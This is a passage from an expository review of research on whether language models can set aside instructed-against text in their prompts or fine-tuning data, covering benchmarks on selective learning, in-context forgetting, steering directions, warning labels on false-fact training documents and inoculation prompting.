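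The retrieval results need the same care. With only the best-matching document-instruction pairs in the prompt, Qwen's selectivity rose from 2.7 to 19.0, but its accuracy fell from 97.4 to 81.5. Both scores moved by about 16 points, as they would if the system sometimes failed to fetch the right document, because a model can't use text it never receives, whether or not it should. HippoRAG, a more elaborate retrieval method, seems to have found the right document more often, so Llama's accuracy went up and its selectivity went down. The largest gap in the right direction, for Gemma with retrieval, is only four points.

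A model may use an excluded fact for at least three reasons. It may miss the instruction. It may register the instruction but fail to apply it to the right sentence. Or it may apply the instruction correctly and still be unable to give its original answer, because the sentence in the prompt has made another answer more probable. A reminder should fix the first problem, but it won't help a model that can't answer "Africa" while "Antarctica" is in its prompt.

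### Overlooking the instruction

Models follow instructions less reliably when they have other tasks to do. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models additional tasks along with formatting rules that a program can check. The extra tasks lowered compliance with the rules, most of all for DeepSeek-V3.1, where it fell by about ten points on average. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to follow all the formatting instructions above raised compliance from 67–87 percent to 90–100 percent.

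This explanation does not account well for the results on the fact benchmark. The instruction was already close to the question, and rewording the prompt made little difference to selectivity. Bennett and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write five versions of the explanatory prompt and kept the one with the best overall result. Across the five, the share of forbidden questions that the model refused ranged from 12.9 to 69.8 percent, but selectivity ranged only from 18.6 to 22.0 percent. In the main test, Gemma3-12B refused 86.4 percent of the forbidden questions and still scored 1.2 on selectivity. The instructions to refuse were in the same place and named the same categories of fact, so Gemma was not skipping instructions in general.

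Formats are the exception. When instructed to adopt a document's format, every untrained model did so less than one percent of the time, which does look like an oversight. The prompt had worked examples of ignoring and refusing but none of adopting a format, and the model also has to apply a format instruction to questions about other documents.

The comparison of wordings also has a gap, because it varied the explanation around the instructions but not the instructions themselves. An instruction to refuse specifies exactly what to reply when a user asks. An instruction to learn one category tells the model to memorise those facts and exclude the others, but only the worked example covers how to answer a question about the others. A model could reasonably take "exclude" as advice about what matters most in the document rather than a ban on using the rest. Putting the full rule from the worked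 example into every instruction would have been a fairer test.

### Applying it to the right text

Llama3-8B can work out fairly well which facts an instruction covers if it does so in writing. In another of Bennett and colleagues' comparisons, the same untrained model marked each fact in a document to keep, drop or refuse, and then copied the permitted facts into a note. When it later answered questions with only its notes in the prompt, its selectivity was 84.7 percent. It made no use of this ability to sort facts when the whole document was in its prompt. Scoring by the first token prevents a model from sorting the facts in writing before it replies, and a model that reasons at length first might do better.

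Other evidence makes this less certain. In the stream task from *Unable to Forget*, the model has to report the latest value of each label. The label "visual art", for example, may change from Braque to Pollock, then to Basquiat and finally to "seascape", with changes to other labels mixed in. The prompt names the labels both before and after the stream. With $n$ values per label, accuracy fell roughly as

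$$A(n) \approx a - b \log n,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, so each doubling of $n$ cost about the same number of percentage points. The researchers went from 3 values per label to 400, by which point most of the small and medium-sized models were at or near zero. The length of the prompt was not the main cause. When the researchers kept the length constant and changed only how many of the 46 labels they asked about, Llama 4 Maverick went from nearly 100 percent with two labels to under 5 percent with all 46.

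One version of the prompt asked the models to first work out where the relevant values were. They correctly answered that the values were at the very end, but did no better. The researchers also compared four models with counterparts that write out their reasoning, and only one of these counterparts did better.

The instruction to forget a label's earlier values helped little overall and even lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini. The models connected the instruction with the right label, but then often answered with the values it was meant to rule out. In a version with 20 values per label, the researchers gave the instruction for some of the labels. Wrong answers clustered among the values just before the instruction, but only for the labels it named. Perhaps naming the label again right after its old values made those values easier to retrieve.

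A staged exchange worked much better than any plain request. The researchers inserted it 120 changes before the end of the stream. It consisted of a question about the current values, an invented reply from the model, and a new user message announcing a fresh list. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 values per label as it normally did at 30 to 45. A sentence that only announced a new session had little effect. The staged exchange makes everything before it look like a completed task, which is useful when all the earlier text is obsolete, but not when the model should learn one line of a document and ignore the next.

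Old text can strongly influence a model's answers even when the prompt doesn't mention forgetting. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first value of each label or the latest. With 3 values per label, average accuracy was about 94 percent on both questions. With 300, it was 24.6 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest. In people, new material usually disrupts memory of the old instead. When models got the latest value wrong, 56.1 percent of the errors were other values of the same label, and only 0.2 percent were values that had appeared nowhere in the stream. Chattaraj and Raj suspect, but did not test, that the cause is attention, the step in which the network uses earlier words to process the current one. Early words can affect how the network processes every later word, but not the other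 way round, so the early ones may gain too much influence.

Their models had no instruction to ignore anything, so the study measures how much outdated text affects their answers, not whether they can disregard it when asked. The study is relevant to the clinic because old transcripts might come before the current protocols in a prompt. But the effect was weak with three values per label, and a clinic is unlikely to have 300 versions of a dose in one prompt. On the fact benchmark, by contrast, a single false sentence was enough to mislead models.

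### Getting back to the original answer

One likely reason for the difference is that the right answer is in the prompt in the streams, whereas a model that ignores the sentence about Angola has to produce "Africa" from its weights. Its prompt also contains "Antarctica" in a sentence worded much like the question. Ordinary training encourages a model to repeat what followed similar words earlier, because this is often a good way to predict text.

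The models had evidently learned many of the true answers that they failed to give when the full documents were in the prompt. Llama3-8B preferred the true answer for 84.7 percent of the facts to ignore when its prompt contained only notes, compared with 22.0 percent when it contained the full documents.

Specificity comes closest to showing directly that the text itself blocks those answers. A model needs no instruction to recognise that a sentence about Angola doesn't concern Kenya, yet Gemma3-12B gave the true answer to only 30.1 percent of such neighbourhood questions. Some of these errors may reflect gaps in its knowledge. But with retrieval, which leaves fewer false sentences in the prompt, the figure rose to 44.8 percent, so the surrounding text probably accounts for at least about 15 points of the loss. Retrieval raised Qwen's figure by about nine points and barely changed Llama's.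 If false sentences about one country can displace a model's answer about another, a model might struggle to answer "Africa" even when it correctly identifies the Angola sentence as one to disregard.

The preference benchmark fits this explanation, because the listed replies always include the recommendation that the model would make to a stranger. Llama3-8B, again untrained and with all the conversations in its prompt, picked the reply that fitted the user's preference on 49.8 percent of questions about the topic to learn and 29.2 percent of those about topics to ignore. This gap of 20.6 points is far from reliable selection, but it is much larger than the same model's gap on facts. Preferences may also be easier to ignore because they have to influence a choice about something new, whereas a question about a fact closely resembles the sentence in the document.

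None of this clearly shows whether the model never tried to set the sentence aside or tried and failed. A direct test would be to ask the model which facts the instruction excludes, and then ask it the question. If it listed the Angola sentence and still answered "Antarctica", the problem would be in recovering the original answer.

### Larger and newer models

Models of 8 to 14 billion weights are small by current standards, and their scores don't show what larger ones can do. Chattaraj and Raj combine each model's accuracy at all levels from 3 to 300 values into a single score with a maximum of about 188. On the latest values, the 39 models averaged 85, but Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170.3. The individual scores may not be fully reliable. On the first values, GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 have identical totals, although with 300 values per label o1 was still 100 percent accurate and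 GPT-5 only 38 percent, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

Size alone doesn't seem to determine how well a model ignores outdated values. In *Unable to Forget*, larger models resisted them better, but Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relation between size and accuracy on the latest values in their more varied group of models. Reasoning models did worst, with o1 scoring 22.0 on the latest values despite its near-perfect score on the first values.

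*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICF-Bench, a test of 2,000 multi-turn dialogues, which are closer to ordinary conversation than streams of labels are. The paper defines in-context forgetting as the ability to selectively forget interfering information in the prompt while retaining what is useful, without any change to the weights. Advanced models did well on these dialogues when there was nothing to forget and much worse when there was. Models that remembered the dialogue better were not better at forgetting, which matches the results for Qwen and Gemma, which read the documents more closely but were no more selective. The effect of length varied between scenarios, so shortening the prompt is not a general remedy. The drop in performance shows that interfering text hurts performance, but any of the three failures could explain it.

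Results on a related task suggest that newer models have not solved the problem either. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put whole conversations in the prompt, including users' later requests to forget something. GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from June 2026, answered as requested on 26.8 percent of the questions about that information, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September, on 53.6 percent. For most of these questions, the right response was that the information was unavailable. The models did not have to recover an original answer, so that difficulty can't be the only obstacle. The longest conversations ran to about 379,000 tokens, and a model may well have missed a request in the middle. Repeating the request just before the question, like the reminder that worked for formatting rules, would be an easy test of this.

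## Why models fine-tuned to ignore text still use it

A model may disregard a learning instruction because it has never been trained to follow one. Bennett and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two versions of Llama-3 on the same documents, instructions and questions as GNM. The fine-tuned in-context model has everything in its prompt, while the other version receives only what a retrieval program fetches for the question, up to four document-instruction pairs. The training includes questions about facts to ignore, so it penalises leaks directly.

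| System | Document's answer given for facts to learn (accuracy) | Document's answer given for facts to ignore (100 − selectivity) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all documents in the prompt | 76.4 | 78.0 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuned, all documents in the prompt | 79.1 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 73.2 | 71.0 | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 74.5 | 38.2 | 61.8 |

After training, the in-context model treated the two kinds of fact differently, which the untrained model hardly did. But it still gave the document's answer for almost half of the facts it should have ignored and failed to use a fifth of those it should have learned. GNM did better on both counts, with an accuracy of 95.8 and a selectivity of 77.4.

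The retrieval model is more selective than the in-context model, partly because it sometimes fails to fetch the right document. Missed documents can't be the whole reason, because its use of ignored facts is 10.3 points lower while its accuracy is only 4.6 points lower. A shorter prompt seems to help a little. Both models learned the training formats perfectly, but in the test the in-context model adopted the XML formats only 4.4 percent of the time and the retrieval model never did.

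The in-context model did far worse when one instruction combined learning with refusing, such as an instruction to memorise only the facts about countries, refuse questions about companies and ignore everything else. It gave the document's answer for every fact it should have learned, but also for 96 percent of those it should have ignored. Its selectivity was therefore 4.0 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for the same model without training. Crowded prompts and unfamiliar topics cannot explain the result, because each prompt held a single document and all the categories came from the training data.

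The model most likely learned a shortcut in training, where every instruction to refuse one category also told it to learn the rest of the document. A model that treated any mention of refusing as an instruction to use everything else would score near 100 on accuracy and near zero on selectivity, as this one did. The fine-tuned retrieval model, trained on the same questions, scored 25.1 on selectivity, and GNM's selectivity also fell, to 51.1. Adding a few combined instructions to the training data would be an easy way to test this explanation.

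### Steered answers and drifting answers

On the preference benchmark, the in-context model looks much better, with an overall score of 90.5 and a Leak of 10.5 percent. It kept its no-memory answer on 82.3 percent of the questions about ignored preferences. Of the answers it changed, 59.5 percent matched the ignored preference.

A changed answer doesn't by itself show that the model used the ignored text. A longer prompt, or a preference that the model is allowed to remember, could also change a close choice between two options. Such changes should match the ignored preference only about a third of the time, so 59.5 percent suggests that the sentence stating the preference is influencing the answers. On the same questions, only 32.8 percent of GNM's changes matched the ignored preference, so the matching options are not simply more likely to be chosen than the rest.

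This gives a rough estimate of how many leaks come from the text. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which the ignored text steers the answer, and $d$ the share on which the answer drifts evenly among the three other options. Then

$$\text{Leak} = s + \frac{d}{3}, \qquad 1 - \text{Preserved} = s + d,$$

and therefore

$$s = \frac{3 \times \text{Leak} - (1 - \text{Preserved})}{2}.$$

For the in-context model, $s = (31.5 - 17.7)/2 = 6.9$ percent, so about two thirds of its leaks come from the text. The rest are drift that happened to match the preference. For GNM, the estimate is about zero, although GNM changed its answers slightly more often.

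Bennett and colleagues repeated the preference experiment with six random seeds, which change the course of training but not the data. The in-context model's Leak averaged 8.5 percent (range 6.8 to 10.5), and an average of 58.9 percent of its changes leaked (range 54.2 to 61.5). GNM's Leak never exceeded 6.1 percent, which is below the in-context model's lowest. The main results use the in-context model's worst run, so they show a gap of 4.4 points of Leak, while the average gap is 3.3. The in-context model was also better at keeping its no-memory answers in all six runs, averaging 85.5 percent to GNM's 80.9. The bias towards ignored preferences is therefore stable across seeds, but the fact benchmark has no such replication.

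The bias became much stronger when the instruction only implied its aim. Bennett and colleagues replaced each instruction with a remark such as "I'd like your future vacation suggestions to suit me better", without retraining either model. The in-context model's Leak rose to 29.4 percent, and 85.8 percent of its changes matched an ignored preference. By the formula above, the text steered 27 percent of the answers. It is a little harsh to call all of these failures, since the user never tells the model to ignore anything. A user who wants better vacation suggestions may well be happy for an assistant to remember what she likes to eat.

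### The text is still there

Bennett and colleagues attribute GNM's advantage to the information bottleneck of its compressed memory. They argue that a model with the whole document in its prompt struggles to ignore the irrelevant parts. This explanation of the leaks depends on four premises: the model can still attend to the ignored text, it must decide at every question which instruction governs which fact, training rewards copying from the prompt, and the test instructions name unfamiliar categories.

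The premise about attention is true by design, because the in-context model processes every document again for each question. In very long tests the oldest documents no longer fit, and on the preference benchmark the prompt has room for only about 40 conversations. But dropping a conversation also removes the preference the model should learn from it.

Several studies also suggest that text in a prompt affects answers merely by being there. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a model gives a higher score to any token that has already appeared in its prompt, even a random one. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same for whole sentences, including false ones, in 26 models, though the effect was weaker in larger models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which, in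 over 60 percent of cases, even an irrelevant passage made models abandon an answer they had learned. An instruction doesn't remove the effect. In *Task Matters* (2025), models did worse when a passage contradicted what they had learned in training, even on tasks that required only that knowledge.

Experiments on attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer, show that this influence is causal. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave small models a false sentence such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball" and located the heads that pushed answers towards the sentence over the stored fact. They then suppressed the top five heads in models that had not yet been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). The share of answers that followed the false sentence fell by 83 percentage points in Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Suppressing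 five random heads in the late layers made almost no difference. Liu and Chu also reduced the effect by turning off 2 to 4 percent of the heads, without harming performance.

None of these models was trained to ignore text on request, and nobody has yet run the same test on the fine-tuned in-context model. The closest evidence comes from untrained Llama3-8B, which was far more selective when it answered from its own notes. But taking notes also made it sort the facts in writing, so the comparison changes two things at once. A cleaner experiment would let the fine-tuned model read everything, then block its attention to the sentences it was told to ignore when it is asked a question.

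### Matching facts to instructions

The fine-tuned in-context model misses some facts it should use and uses some it should ignore, with an accuracy of 79.1 and a selectivity of 51.5. If the presence of the text were the only problem, the model should use nearly every fact in its prompt. Both kinds of mistake would be expected if the model often failed to identify which facts an instruction covers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the untrained model missed a similar share of the facts to learn, and training may have failed to fix that.

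Choosing among many instructions doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, at least for preferences. When Bennett and colleagues put a single conversation in the prompt, the in-context model's Leak was 9.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent in the main test, which puts up to ten conversations in the prompt. The clarity of the instruction matters much more. In another version of the single-conversation test, the conversation ended with a remark about why the user was sharing all this. An untrained Llama3-8B read the conversation and wrote a one-sentence instruction from it, which the in-context model then used.

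| Instruction, with one conversation in the prompt | Accuracy | Leak | Share of changed answers that leak | Estimated share steered by the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, written by the researchers | 94.8 | 9.6 | 56.9 | 6.0 |
| Implied by the user's remark | 80.6 | 23.2 | 78.9 | 20.1 |
| Explicit, written by Llama3-8B | 91.4 | 9.1 | 54.6 | 5.3 |

The ignored preferences were in the prompt in all three cases, so their presence cannot explain why Leak fell from 23.2 to 9.1 percent. The model evidently leaks much less once another model has worked out the aim and stated it plainly. This benefit depends on how the other model is prompted. When Bennett and colleagues gave it only a generic request for an instruction, it tended to write an instruction to remember everything.

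This is the best evidence that interpreting the instruction is a large part of the problem. It doesn't isolate the next step, deciding which facts a clear instruction covers. To test that step, researchers could mark every sentence in the prompt "use" or "ignore" and count the remaining leaks. If the model still leaked as often as before, that step could not be the cause.

### A habit of copying

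The evidence that training encourages copying is mixed. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues compared models trained on examples that included a supporting text with models trained on examples that didn't. Those trained with the text paid more attention to their prompts and relied less on stored knowledge. This supports the idea that training encourages copying, since the in-context model is trained with documents in its prompt.

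Earlier work found that training can also have the opposite effect, making models rely less on the text in their prompts. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, followed Llama, Mistral and Pythia models through ordinary instruction tuning. The models relied on their prompts more at first, then less and less, even while their scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. Goyal and colleagues trace this to training examples whose text repeats information the model has already stored. Early in training, examples that can't be solved without the text produce the largest errors, so the model learns to attend to it. Later, the model can reduce its remaining errors by using stored knowledge, which shifts its attention away from the text. Adding counterfactual examples helped only on tasks of a similar type. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness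 in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, likewise found that instruction tuning can make models worse at extracting information that a user provides.

The study by Pandere and colleagues helps reconcile these findings. Their models followed a bare false sentence in 65 to 87 percent of cases before instruction tuning and in 22 to 37 percent afterwards. When the researchers expanded the same falsehood into a coherent passage, the tuned models still followed it in 88 to 99 percent of cases. So ordinary tuning made these models less likely to follow unsupported contradictions but gave them little protection against a coherent false passage.

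Bennett and colleagues' training on facts doesn't especially reward copying the document's answer. For an instruction to learn one category, it samples one question about a fact to learn, one about a fact to ignore and one about a neighbouring fact, so the document's answer is right for one question in three. For an instruction to refuse, it samples two questions about refused facts, one about a fact to learn and two about neighbours, so the document's answer is right for one in five. The training on preferences does favour copying, because it weights errors on preferences to learn three times as heavily as errors on those to ignore. Yet the in-context model is far more selective on preferences than on facts. GNM was trained on the same questions, so the choice of questions alone cannot explain the gap between the two systems.

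An older experiment suggests how training could cause mistakes in both directions. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, wanted a model to follow its prompt when the text there answered the question, and to fall back on stored knowledge when it didn't. They called their method knowledge-aware fine-tuning. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the fine-tuned one, $q$ the question, $c$ the text and $a$ the answer that the text supports, the training targets are

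$$M'(c + q) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } c \text{ answers } q \\ M(q) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second line uses the answer the model gives without the text, like the no-memory answer on the preference benchmark. The researchers also trained the model to give the false answer when the text was counterfactual. On PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, the method was 24 times as good as standard fine-tuning at making the model follow a text that contradicted its knowledge, and 6 times as good at stopping it from taking answers from irrelevant text.

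Li and colleagues also found that noisy training examples, whose correct answer doesn't follow from the accompanying text, teach a model to ignore its prompt in general. Even without counterfactual examples, removing most of this noise raised the share of counterfactual texts that the model followed, from 15 to 52 percent for a 62-billion-weight PaLM and from 37 to 69 percent for T5 XXL. Until a model has learned what the instruction covers, it can't distinguish a training question about an ignored fact from noise, because the document says "Antarctica" and the correct answer is "Africa". Training on such questions might make the model rely a little less on all its documents, which would limit its accuracy without making it very selective. This explanation would fit the in-context model's results on facts, but nobody has tested it.

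Li and colleagues train their model to ignore text that does not answer the question. A learning instruction may require a model to ignore a sentence that does answer it, so their method does not itself solve the problem of learning instructions. A model trained their way would answer "Antarctica" whatever the instruction said.

### Unfamiliar categories

The format results show that the in-context model can learn something perfectly in training and still fail to extend it to a new kind. Perhaps it also learned to exclude sports or companies, but not whatever category an instruction names. But the model can also fail when the categories are familiar, as they were in the combined instructions, where selectivity was only 4.0 percent. And unfamiliar categories don't always make it fail, since it scored 90.5 on the preference test, where every topic to learn was new.

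To test this premise on its own, researchers would need to compare the same model's selectivity on familiar and unfamiliar categories, using ordinary instructions and new facts. Bennett and colleagues have suitable documents with familiar categories, but used them only to decide when to stop training. The comparison would take little work and could show that much of the in-context model's weakness on facts is a failure to generalise, which more varied training might fix.

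### Models that learned to set the prompt aside

The score of 90.5 on preferences is some evidence against any claim that a model cannot ignore text in its prompt, even though multiple choice makes the original answer easier to recover. In a stronger counterexample, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave a model a passage containing a false fact, such as that Paris is in England. They asked where Paris is and told the model either to ignore the passage or to rely on it alone. A pair of answers counts as correct only if the model says "France" under the first instruction and "England" under the second, so a model that always copies the passage scores zero.

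After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 got 85 to 95 percent of pairs right. An untuned Llama-3.1 8B with ten worked examples in its prompt reached about 88 percent. The fine-tuned model did slightly worse on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, and much worse on arithmetic, where the passage might redefine 5 as 9. It also did poorly when the instruction was a numerical "context weight" instead of a sentence. But on material like its training data, it could ignore a false passage in its prompt.

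To find where in Llama this choice happens, the researchers then ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the outputs of the attention units from one run into the other. Copying them at layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer appeared only in later layers, so the middle layers seem to encode which source to use, and the later ones seem to retrieve the answer from it.

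Next, they searched for a single direction in the network's internal vectors that carries this choice. Let $h$ be the vector at the last word of the prompt after layer 16, and $u$ a direction of length 1. They trained $u$ so that exchanging only the component of $h$ along $u$ between the two runs would also exchange the answers. To control the model, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set that component to a fixed number $c$:

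$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^\top)\,h + c\,u.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so the first term keeps everything in $h$ except its component along $u$. With $c = 6$ the model followed the passage, and with $c = -6$ it followed its stored knowledge. With $c$ set this way, the fine-tuned model got 83 percent of pairs right, compared with 95 percent when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked in the instruction-tuned Llama that had not been trained on the task, which got 73 percent of pairs right without any examples. Across versions of the model, better performance correlated at 0.908 with clearer separation of the two instructions along this direction.

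The 73 percent indicates that when untrained models leaked, the original answer was usually still recoverable despite the false sentence in the prompt. In those cases, the model lacked only a reliable way to choose it.

Later studies have extended this kind of control. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) uses separate models to adjust continuously how much a model relies on its prompt. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) again finds a single direction that allows graded control, in four models from different families. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) applies the idea to images that conflict with what a model expects. On average over six models, steering raised the share of correct pairs from 14.7 to 37.7 percent, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9 percent. The effect is real but much weaker. *Seeing or Knowing?* also notes that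 training created the steering direction, so its success doesn't prove that the original model already used it.

These experiments rule out the simplest version of the explanation, that a model inevitably uses any text it can see. But the task they test is much easier than following a learning instruction. Minder and colleagues gave the model one passage per question, with one instruction that applied to the whole passage. A model with the clinic's transcripts in its prompt has to use one sentence about when to call a doctor and ignore the next one about a dose. The setting along $u$ would therefore have to change with each question, and something would first have to determine whether the answer comes from a sentence the model may use.

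A longer or more careful search for good training settings might also close some of the gap by reducing the in-context model's leaks. On preferences, Bennett and colleagues had to train that model at a tenth of GNM's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) because training collapsed at higher rates. They stopped training each model when its validation error first rose. The in-context model's 10.5 percent is therefore better read as the result of one training recipe than as a limit for models that keep everything in their prompts.

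## Training documents that say what not to believe

The fine-tuned in-context model keeps every document in its prompt, where an unwanted sentence can influence any answer. A developer could instead fine-tune a model on the documents and then discard them. The training text would include the instruction, for example as a note at the top of each of the clinic's transcripts warning that the doses are out of date. The model would answer later questions from its weights alone, without seeing the transcripts or the notes.

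*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) tested notes of this kind and found that they had almost no effect. The notes tell the model to disbelieve a document rather than ignore it, but if the model already rejects the document's claim, disbelieving and ignoring it lead to the same answer.

### Warnings that made little difference

The researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook, and that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. For each claim they generated about 10,000 varied documents that treat it as true. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) mentions Reddit threads that debate whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

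Mayne and colleagues then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story is invented and that nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also put warnings before and after every sentence that mentions the claim. They fine-tuned a separate model on each claim and asked it 50 questions with no document in the prompt. The questions came in four types, and some challenged the model, to check that it was doing more than repeating the text. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

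| How the model met the claim | Belief rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Not at all (before training) | 2.5 |
| Training on documents that present it as true | 92.4 |
| Training on the same documents with warnings before and after | 88.6 |
| Reading the documents and warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3 |
| Training on documents with corrections that give the true version of events | 39.9 |
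| Training on documents that deny it within the sentence | 0 and 7 (two claims) |

The first four rows are for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights. The warnings lowered its belief rate by less than four percentage points, and adding more of them around each sentence made little further difference. GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B showed the same effect. Other labels did no better; the belief rate of Qwen3.5-35B still rose from 12 percent to more than 97 percent when the documents labelled a claim as fiction or as having a 3 percent chance of being true.

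Qwen3.5-397B mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt, so it understood the warnings. It did much better than untrained models did on the fact benchmark, probably because these warnings are long and cover the whole document, and some of the claims are absurd.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in an earlier study, *Believe It or Not* (2025). They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that supported false facts. A disclaimer at the top weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but did little or nothing for plausible ones. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible also had no strong effect. The clinic's old doses are plausible, so a disclaimer may do little to stop the model from believing them. However, the model typically adopted a false fact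 only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents devoted to it. A dose that nurses mention in a few dozen calls would affect the weights far less.

Changing the sentences worked better than labelling them. Corrections, such as a statement that Noah Lyles won the race, more than halved belief, though they worked least well for the more plausible claims. Belief almost disappeared when the researchers generated new documents that deny the claim directly, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." The 7 percent in the table is for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is a dentist. The model denied this when asked openly but sometimes still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. Training on repeated statements that Holloway is not a dentist had evidently linked him with dentistry. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the training score, the rate fell to 1.6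 percent.

### Why predicting the next word can have this effect

Fine-tuning on documents usually means minimising the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

Suppose a document opens with a warning $w$ and then reports, in the words $c$, that Sheeran won. Because $c$ comes later in the document, even a model that fully understood the warning would have to predict it. Training therefore raises $p(c \mid w, \ldots)$, the probability of $c$ given the warning and the rest of the preceding text.

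The weights can change in two ways to achieve this. One change raises the probability of $c$ only after a warning and leaves the model's old answer in place everywhere else. The other raises the probability of $c$ in general, including when someone just asks who won the race. Because every training document that contains the claim also contains the warning, the second change does not increase the training loss. It does harm only later, when someone asks a question without a warning.

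The same reasoning fits the two remedies. When a sentence contains its own denial, the model learns to predict the denial, and making those words more probable everywhere does no harm. A correction also trains the model to produce the real winner's name, which then competes with the false one. But this account shows only that the loss permits false belief. It doesn't explain why training takes the second route rather than the first.

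Mayne and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well. They tested this on Qwen3.5-35B with the claim about Vesuvius. In the first phase, they trained the model on documents with warnings around every relevant sentence, along with 150 open questions about the claim. The model had written the answers before training, so they denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The trained model rejected the claim, yet it predicted unseen documents of the same kind just as well as a model trained without the questions. Both models' loss fell from 2.00 to 1.12. In the second phase, the researchers removed the questions and kept training on the documents, and the model's belief in the claim rose quickly.

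So the weights can fit the documents without adopting the claim, but further training moves them away from that solution. This is good evidence for some kind of bias. It doesn't show that the first-phase model had learned to heed warnings. All its extra questions were about Vesuvius, so it may have learned only to deny that one eruption.

The explanations for this bias are conjectures. Penman suggests that a warning may have too few tokens compared with the document it describes. The sentence-level warnings are evidence against this, since they make up a much larger share of the text and barely helped. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn how to treat them.

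The cause can't be that models always learn fiction as fact, because they correctly identify Harry Potter as a character in a novel. However, many other documents describe him as one, which has the same effect as a denial. In the experiments on invented claims, models have no such documents to learn from.

### Labels that a model has learned to use

A label can affect what a model absorbs if the label made a difference in earlier training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), using the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a meaningless alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training examples were definitions that linked an alias to a person, and others were questions, such as what xyz did (the answer is "Queen"). Each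 definition began with one of two random six-character tags.

In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other never did. A model could therefore predict the answers better by using the first kind and discounting the second. The second stage had no questions, only definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags. All of these definitions were correct, so the tags were the only systematic difference between the two groups.

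Pythia then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, and the training loss was nearly the same for both groups. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and describe the difference as small but significant. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion weights, and it weakened when each update averaged over more examples.

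One result suggests that the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases defined with a third tag it had never seen than on those defined with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. In a separate test without the first stage, they used the words "is" and "isn't" as the tags. Pythia's answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "isn't" statements when it was asked for names, but not when it was asked about attributes such as a person's country.

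*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the main effect as the model inferring each source's reliability from whether its statements agree with the rest of the training data. This may explain the contrast with *Negation Neglect*, where the warnings already have a meaning in English but no training example penalises the model for disregarding them. The first-stage questions, by contrast, penalise Pythia for trusting the wrong tag. The obvious remedy would be to train on many labelled facts together with material that shows which of them are false. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this with mixed to negative results, so the remedy may need far more examples, or may not work for long documents at all. Even in the successful experiment, the tags changed how much the model absorbed but did not stop it from absorbing the wrong definitions.

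### Requesting a trait so that it doesn't spread

Instructions in the training text do limit what a model learns when they ask for the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. The researchers repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish." added to the prompt of every example. When they removed the line for the test, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

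The method can also work when applied to only part of a dataset. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, the trained model used Spanish about 60 percent of the time. Adding the line about Spanish to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

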